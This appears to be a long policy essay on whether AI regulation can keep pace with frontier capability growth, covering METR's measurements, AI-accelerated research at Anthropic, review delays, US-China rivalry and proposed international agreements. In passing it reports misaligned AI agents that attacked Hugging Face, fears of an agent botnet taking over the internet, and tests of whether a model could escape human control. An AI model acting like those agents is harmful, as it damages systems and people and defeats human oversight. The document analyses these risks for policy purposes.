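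Critics see the share sales as a motive for the safety warnings. Within about two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic warned about dangerous AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*). Tech Trenches lists similar coincidences through November. But these companies release products and raise money so often that almost any safety announcement would fall close to one or the other.

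Anthropic disclosed the delay in October among the risks to its business, and did not present it as safety leadership until eleven days after its shares began trading. A company using the delay to attract investors would have advertised it before the shares were sold. Reputation may therefore explain how Anthropic publicised the delay, but it does not explain well why Anthropic delayed.

Pressure from staff probably mattered, since frontier developers compete hard for researchers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Amodei published his first call for a slowdown four days later, although he had probably begun writing it earlier. According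 to a researcher named Marks, quoted by Fortune (2026), more senior employees tend to be more worried. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" if you take the stakes seriously (Willison (2026)).

Mills's report of 24 November gives the fullest account of what employees think. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models so powerful that many staff no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of these models feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

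The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how many people at either company hold these views. It also can't have caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company had disclosed the delay a month earlier.

Both companies replied without disputing the concerns. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the pretraining delay and said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company committed in its reply to stop training if its own researchers conclude that it should. After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*). Public testimony would help show how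 widely staff share these fears and whether executives have overruled them.

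## Whether capability is outrunning the capacity to oversee it

A six-week delay hardly matters in medicine, where a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators, according to Amodei's June policy essay. It matters more in frontier AI because models improve so quickly. Whether officials can keep up depends on how fast models gain abilities and how long it takes to write a rule, put it into force and check that companies follow it.

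### How fast the models are improving

METR tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then checks which ones the model can complete. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

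When the horizon's doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 months, its annual growth rises from about 3.3-fold to tenfold.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. The index has no natural zero, so it can show that progress has sped up but not that one model is twice as capable as another.

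Both measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

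Results from inside the companies are also more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A 27-hour horizon would suggest much better results. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

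Naam is persuasive about the level of ability but less so about the trend. In March OpenAI's agents completed only 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies this length should have nearly quadrupled, and OpenAI's figures are too coarse to rule that out. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate, and that rate is more relevant to a company deciding whether it can stop checking the work.

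### What METR found inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the researchers.

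thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI helping with research. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

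In informal polls and interviews, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If progress has only doubled, either they overestimate how much AI helps or it mostly speeds up work that wasn't limiting the pace of research.

Other developers report less acceleration. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.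 But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

OpenAI and Google were reporting on themselves. METR is an outsider, and thezvi notes that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes a wishful reading of the data less likely. METR still relied on data that Anthropic chose to provide. There is good evidence that progress on software tasks has sped up across the industry, but the evidence that AI has doubled the pace of a developer's research comes from one company.

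### How long a rule takes

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. (Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing development on purpose, which is one proposed answer to the problem.) Law lags partly because legislatures are slow and partly because a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same difficulty for AI, where a risk that does not exist yet is hard to regulate but may already be too high by the time officials understand it well.

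The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, those duties began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. That span overstates the delay for frontier models, which the original proposal did not address, but two of those years came after the law was finished.

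California was faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the state had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stronger bill that the governor vetoed. The process took almost two years if counted from that bill's introduction. SB 53 moved quickly partly because it required less, mainly disclosures that several companies already made.

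Reports meant to inform lawmakers go out of date too. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025, and its leaders had published an early update by October. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained that a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. In June 2026, Amodei worried that the first serious government measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

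### Delays measured in doublings

One way to compare the two speeds is to divide a delay by the doubling time. A delay of *d* months contains *d*/3.6 doublings, so the length of the longest task a model can do grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6) in that time. A 90-day review, for example, lasts 2.96 months, or 0.82 doublings, which means growth by a factor of about 1.8. The last column of the table uses the older, slower trend, in case the recent pace does not last or does not carry over to real work.

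| Delay | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0.16 | 12% | 0.08 |
| 30-day voluntary federal review | 0.27 | 21% | 0.14 |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run | 0.38 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 90-day review in the first draft of the federal order | 0.82 | 77% | 0.42 |
| One year between a duty and its enforcement | 3.3 | about tenfold | 1.7 |

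The first four rows are delays to a developer, so the growth shows roughly how far rivals could advance while one company waits. The last row is a delay to the regulator, so the growth shows how far the whole field could advance before anyone can enforce the rule.

Even the longest review the White House considered would have delayed a model by less than one doubling time. The EU's year without enforcement powers was about four times as long as that review. So governments have lost more time by starting late than they have required, or even asked, developers to wait. A regulator wanting to act within half a doubling time would have about 55 days.

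California's next step could take longer. If the legislature turns the November report into an ordinary law in 2027, the law will take effect in January 2028, more than 13 months after the report. At the current pace, task length would double 3.7 times in that period, an increase of about 13-fold.

### What the doublings leave out

The horizon measures the length of the software tasks a model can finish half the time. The harm a model could do also depends on its skill in specific areas such as hacking, its safeguards, the systems it can reach and whether it follows its instructions, so a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger. Danger may barely change over several doublings of the horizon and then rise sharply when a model becomes able to complete every step of an attack.

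In September, for example, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months (1.7 to 3.3 doublings) a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But his warning depends on the agents being as badly aligned as those in July, and better training could make the same increase in ability much less dangerous.

The table can also overstate how effective a review is, because internal use of a model continues while its release is delayed. The systems behind the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, were unreleased. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, The Indian Express reports. A 90-day review before release would not have slowed any research they did in-house. By contrast, the delay to Anthropic's training run and the proposed wait before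 a model may help build its successor both apply to development itself.

### Why progress is getting harder to measure

A test stops being useful for measuring the best models when they pass nearly all of it. By the spring, METR's older tasks had almost reached that point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate for one model with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so the uncertainty was as large as 13 months of progress at the current rate.

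Replacing outdated tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. If two specialists attempt each task, they need at least 3,200 hours, and their time alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost rises as models improve because the tasks have to get longer.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the evidence that does exist. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

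Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets.

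Companies also create a gap in oversight when they keep their strongest models in-house. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace of progress has not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. A government that tests only the models companies sell could therefore miss a change in pace for months.

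### Whether the testers can keep up

Public testing bodies started small. In 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI, and the European Commission said its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $50 million a day. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISI's initial funding in about five hours and the British taskforce's in two and a half days.

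Those are starting figures, and the three bodies may have much more money now. A tester also needs far less than a developer, because it does not have to train the models it examines. Comparing their budgets is less useful than checking whether the tester can finish its work before the model goes on sale.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) examined the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

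Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, which makes 30 a year, and CAISI has one team, which takes 30 days to test each model. The team can test about 12 a year. The other 18 go on sale without a completed test, although the test is legally mandatory. Three teams could test all 30, so this shortage would be fairly cheap to fix.

Funding alone will not produce the tests, though. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model, two of the main dangers named in OpenAI's plan. The plan leaves CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it will test. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan worries most that Congress could override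 state laws before the federal tests exist.

Companies' internal capacity for safety work is growing faster. OpenAI says the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September 2026. Over those eight months, METR's trend implies time horizons grew nearly fivefold. The two figures measure different things, and safety researchers get help from better AI. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think hiring alone is helping safety work catch up.

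### Rules that don't have to keep pace

A law does not have to change as fast as the technology it governs. A rule can require developers to have certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, and it then applies to every later model without another vote. For example, Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

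Such a rule would remove the wait for new legislation, but it works only if someone notices in time that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic's safety policy offers a test, because it sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of the company's research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

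METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. If the July models had crossed it, the announcement came 118 days late, a little more than one doubling time.

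That is much better than the years a new law can take. But the delay arose at a company that was measuring itself closely and had invited an outside assessor. The disagreement was over a difference smaller than the measurement error. The same problem would arise with a legal threshold, and a company could also lose months of work by reporting that it had crossed the line. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous, but this would restrict some safe models.

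Evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay further, because they would not need to wait for a release or a published report. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders with good access can find things the public did not know. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff will now have "employee-like" access there.

For now, the company decides whether to grant that access. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't send its examiners away, and the examiners work for an authority that can act on what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to stop anything. METR also isn't wholly separate from the industry it examines. Anthropic offered one co-author of the report a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's rules now require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that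 some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees.

A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and requiring them to send unredacted findings to officials who can act on them. Congress could see the evidence from Anthropic without waiting for such a law. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and recommends that members read METR's full report.

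## Whether rivalry between countries limits what any government can require

Even a government with full access to its own developers can't inspect or slow down developers abroad. One of the main arguments against AI regulation is that complying with a rule takes time that foreign rivals don't lose, and if it takes enough time, a country without the rule will take the lead. Developers there would then build the dangerous models anyway, and their government would gain whatever military and economic power the best AI brings.

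In the United States, the feared rival is China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from early 2025. Senator Ted Cruz said the country should out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could harm competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

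Europe has less of a lead to lose, so critics of its rules warn about lost investment and products instead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The critics are right about products, since GovAI found that 11 percent of model releases reached the EU late or never. Their claim about investment is weaker, because the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

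### How the fear spreads between governments

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the AI race first and write the rules afterwards. American politicians justify it by pointing to China's ambitions. Chinese leaders describe AI in similar terms. In 2025 President Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. China's ambassador to the United Nations had earlier accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Each side's speeches give the other more reason to believe it is in a race.

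The fear also weakens international agreements, because neither government wants a limit that might restrain it more than its rival. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but its only firm commitment was to meet again. Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation, in which countries drop safeguards to protect themselves from each other and all become more vulnerable. Similarly, companies in Gan's model would gain from slowing down together but not alone.

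The evidence is better for the American half of this account. Abiri's main Chinese example is the 2023 rules on generative AI. Officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft but kept strict controls on content, and Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and revised texts.

### Whether deregulation buys security

Abiri argues that giving up regulation to compete with other countries makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than careless development takes away.

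Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Methods spread through published research, open models and researchers who change jobs. This is a good argument against hoping for permanent dominance. But a short lead is also easier to lose, so someone who fears falling behind could cite the same figures.

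Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. For example, the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but even the shorter review takes long enough for AI time horizons to double almost three times at METR's recent rate. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

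The argument about security is stronger. Abiri expects AI first to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation, then to help people make biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls. A country that skips safeguards may create tools that its enemies can steal or copy, and it gains little by being first to a system it can't control. The Hugging Face breach in July fits this view because an American developer's models caused it, without any foreign attacker.

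But a supporter of racing can accept all of this and reply that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as dangerous. Abiri gives a country good reason to make its own models safe, but whether it should also slow down depends on how close and how careful its rivals are.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates of the US lead over China in AI range from almost nothing to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relies mainly on Epoch AI, which compares when models of similar ability became public. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, as estimated by Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a more recent comparison.

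| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese models, by public release date | About 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best US and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks | 3 percent (83.4 against 81.1) |
| Artificial Analysis, late November 2026 | Best US and Chinese scores on an index of many benchmarks | 65 points against 47 |
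| Mozilla, September 2026 | Closed US models and open-weight competitors | Just over 4 months |

The Bloomberg figure is the outlier, and it probably understates the gap. When the leading models all do well on a test, a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and American developers released several stronger models in the following weeks. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

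Mozilla's figure is for open-weight models, so it includes some that aren't Chinese and excludes Chinese models that are closed. Epoch's estimate for open-weight models is also about four months.

Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the gap between American and Chinese models could now grow to nine months because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk adds about two months to estimates of the gap based on release dates, because American companies tend to keep their best models in-house for longer.

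### How distillation changes the cost of a pause

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can take millions of requests. One campaign that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks. China denies American accusations that it extracts capabilities from US models.

Leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to the think tank IFP. IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months, but the evidence for that number is scarce and includes experiments that DeepSeek published on its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that following closely behind helps even more, partly because training data gets cheaper within months.

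The American lead depends partly on what American companies release. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from American chips, models and data.

Suppose American developers stopped improving their models and Chinese developers kept their usual pace. By a rough calculation, the Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months if copying helped them all the way, or in about 13 if they had to rely on their own methods and computing. If the Americans continued at half speed, catching up would take 14 to 26 months. By comparison, Amodei suggests waiting two to three months before a new model may help build its successor, though the wait would apply again with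 each new model.

Delaying releases reduces the American lead even less. If American companies held every finished model for six more months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, because the American companies would keep improving their models in-house. That also means the delay would not slow development.

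Limits on computing power or AI-run research would slow AI development in the United States and reduce the country's lead. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would probably still be ahead. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computing power loses proportionally less capability.

New defences could change these estimates. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If these defences hold, the American lead should grow, but delaying a release would do less to protect that lead because there would be less copying to interrupt. But the defences may not hold, because customers who use a model for programming still have to see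 the code it writes and the tools it uses, and a rival can train on those.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei accepts a version of the competition argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting a clear answer from none of them. Without one, "get ahead first" can be a reason to postpone any rule, however large the lead already is.

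Qian also examines advantages that would supposedly let China catch up during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't replace missing chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

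These points are convincing for a slowdown of some months, but less so for one of several years, which would give China time to build more of its own chips. Opponents of a particular rule could make their case much more precise by estimating how many months it would delay development and how many of those months China could use.

### What China requires of its developers

The argument that rivalry limits regulation is weaker if the rival also regulates. China's 2023 rules require companies to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values" before offering generative AI to the public. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials assessed it, according to a study that Abiri cites. Later approvals were faster, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025.

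These rules can delay a product, but they mostly protect the government's control over information. They also cover only products for the public, so a Chinese developer can train a model and use it in-house without passing the assessment.

Policy is starting to address other dangers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that a government framework published in September added the risk of losing control of AI, and that officials plan a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Companies have changed too:

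- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for severe risks.
- DeepSeek paid an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages.

Safety reports were rare to begin with. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance has set up a team to study the risks of more capable models.

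Moonshot's and Zhipu's decisions are the best signs that safety now constrains Chinese developers, because they changed what users got and when, which a report or an outside test may not do. For now, though, a shortage of chips seems to hold these companies back more than safety concerns do. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacked computing power. Chinese officials also suspect that American calls for a slower pace are meant to hamper their industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

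### When one market's rules spread

Competition can also spread strict rules. A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow its rules, and may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product worldwide than to make a separate version for each market. Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products and privacy practices far outside Europe. The effect is strongest when the market is too big to abandon and the product is hard to make in separate versions.

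A company trains a base model once, at great cost, so a rule about training or about testing the finished model will usually affect every customer. But the company can easily delay a release or leave out a feature in one region. Companies have chosen to do this in Europe, where GovAI counted late releases and Apple decided to keep its new Siri off phones.

There is little evidence so far that the EU's AI Act has changed frontier models outside the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, and Meta refused. But the three signatories had already published safety policies, so their signatures don't show that the EU changed how they treat customers in other countries.

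The clearest case of one country's rule having a worldwide effect is the US government's June order, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline everywhere. Laws can also spread when legislators copy them, as New York largely did with California's SB 53.

Even without a Brussels effect, the competition argument is weaker against a rule tied to a market than against one tied to a developer's home country. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so Chinese and American developers selling there have the same duties, and neither gains an advantage in Europe from weaker rules at home. The Act can still slow a company down relative to rivals that stay out of Europe.

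### The US–China incident channel

Governments could avoid the problem by adopting the same limits. Amodei makes this the third step of his plan, after outside evaluators and coordination among democracies. He warns that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments comply.

The United States and China agreed to a formal dialogue on AI during President Trump's state visit to China in May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments.

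The planned US-China incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's usefulness will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, state law imposes such duties, but no general federal law imposes them on frontier developers. So even this modest agreement may need the kind of domestic rule that the competition argument is used to discourage.

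The November meeting in Shenzhen added little detail. On 19 November Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply.

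Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one understanding between the United States and China, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He said it would not affect their competition over AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The two governments have therefore promised to keep talking and set up a channel, and have stated a shared principle about military decisions, but none of this requires a developer to test, delay or disclose anything.

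Still, the talks show that rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to hold them, though Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. The Manchester Compact would rest on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

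- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact doesn't yet commit any country to anything. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The institute is better equipped than its American counterpart, whose annual budget of about $10 million is roughly one-eighth as large, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

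The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a signed compact would cover the countries that matter most. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and each government would still have to write the principles into its own law. Trump's position is another obstacle. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Leaders would sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If METR's recent trend continues, the tasks that AI models can complete will be about ten times as long by then.

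## Indicators that would show which force prevails

The Manchester Compact, which leaders may sign in November 2027, will matter only if it leads developers to do something they would not otherwise have done. Counting laws and pledges can't show whether that has happened.

### Why counting rules and pledges doesn't work

Counting rules gives equal weight to one that halts a training run and one that requires a company to disclose what it already publishes. It also leaves out pressure that never becomes a rule, such as the June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

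Developers' public statements are also poor indicators of which force prevails. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Days later, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. A company can release a finished model and still slow down work on the next one, but the essay alone would have given a poor idea of the competitive pressure on Anthropic.

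A better measure is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the rule. Researchers can't observe the second directly, but they can estimate it from the company's earlier plans, from similar companies that the rule doesn't cover, or from what the company does once the rule ends. This is easy for Fable 5, which was on sale before the June order and returned the day after the government lifted it, so the order explains nearly all of the 18 days offline. GPT-5.6 is harder because OpenAI might have delayed its full launch for more testing even without the government's request.

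### A test from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries have a similar problem. A country may have weak schools, bad roads, high taxes and expensive credit at once, and each seems to hold back growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) criticises the usual response, a long list of reforms with no priorities. It advises governments to look for the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would do the most good.

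Their formula for the effect of a distortion, such as a tax or a market failure, is

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂τⱼ

where

- u is the welfare of the average person;
- τⱼ (tau) is the size of distortion j;
- λⱼ (lambda) is the direct gain from reducing that distortion slightly;
- gᵢ is the gap between what activity i is worth to society and what it is worth to the people doing it.

The first term is the direct effect, and the sum covers side effects on everything else that is already distorted. A large distortion can still have a small λ. For example, a heavy tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters in a country where few businesses want to invest. Similarly, an AI law that looks strict can have little effect if it restricts something no developer wanted to do.

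The side effects of regulation matter too. A rule that delays only public releases could lead developers to do more with their models in-house. Hausmann and colleagues show a similar problem in trade, where cutting a tariff on an input can leave a country worse off if the finished product keeps its own tariff.

Nobody can measure λ directly, so economists look for signs of it. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, adapt four from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. If a shortage of skills is what holds a country back:

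1. employers pay a high premium for skilled workers;
2. investment and growth rise when the supply of skills rises;
3. companies try to get round the shortage;
4. industries that need few skills do better than industries that need many.

The last sign is known as "camels and hippos", because a desert suits animals that need little water.

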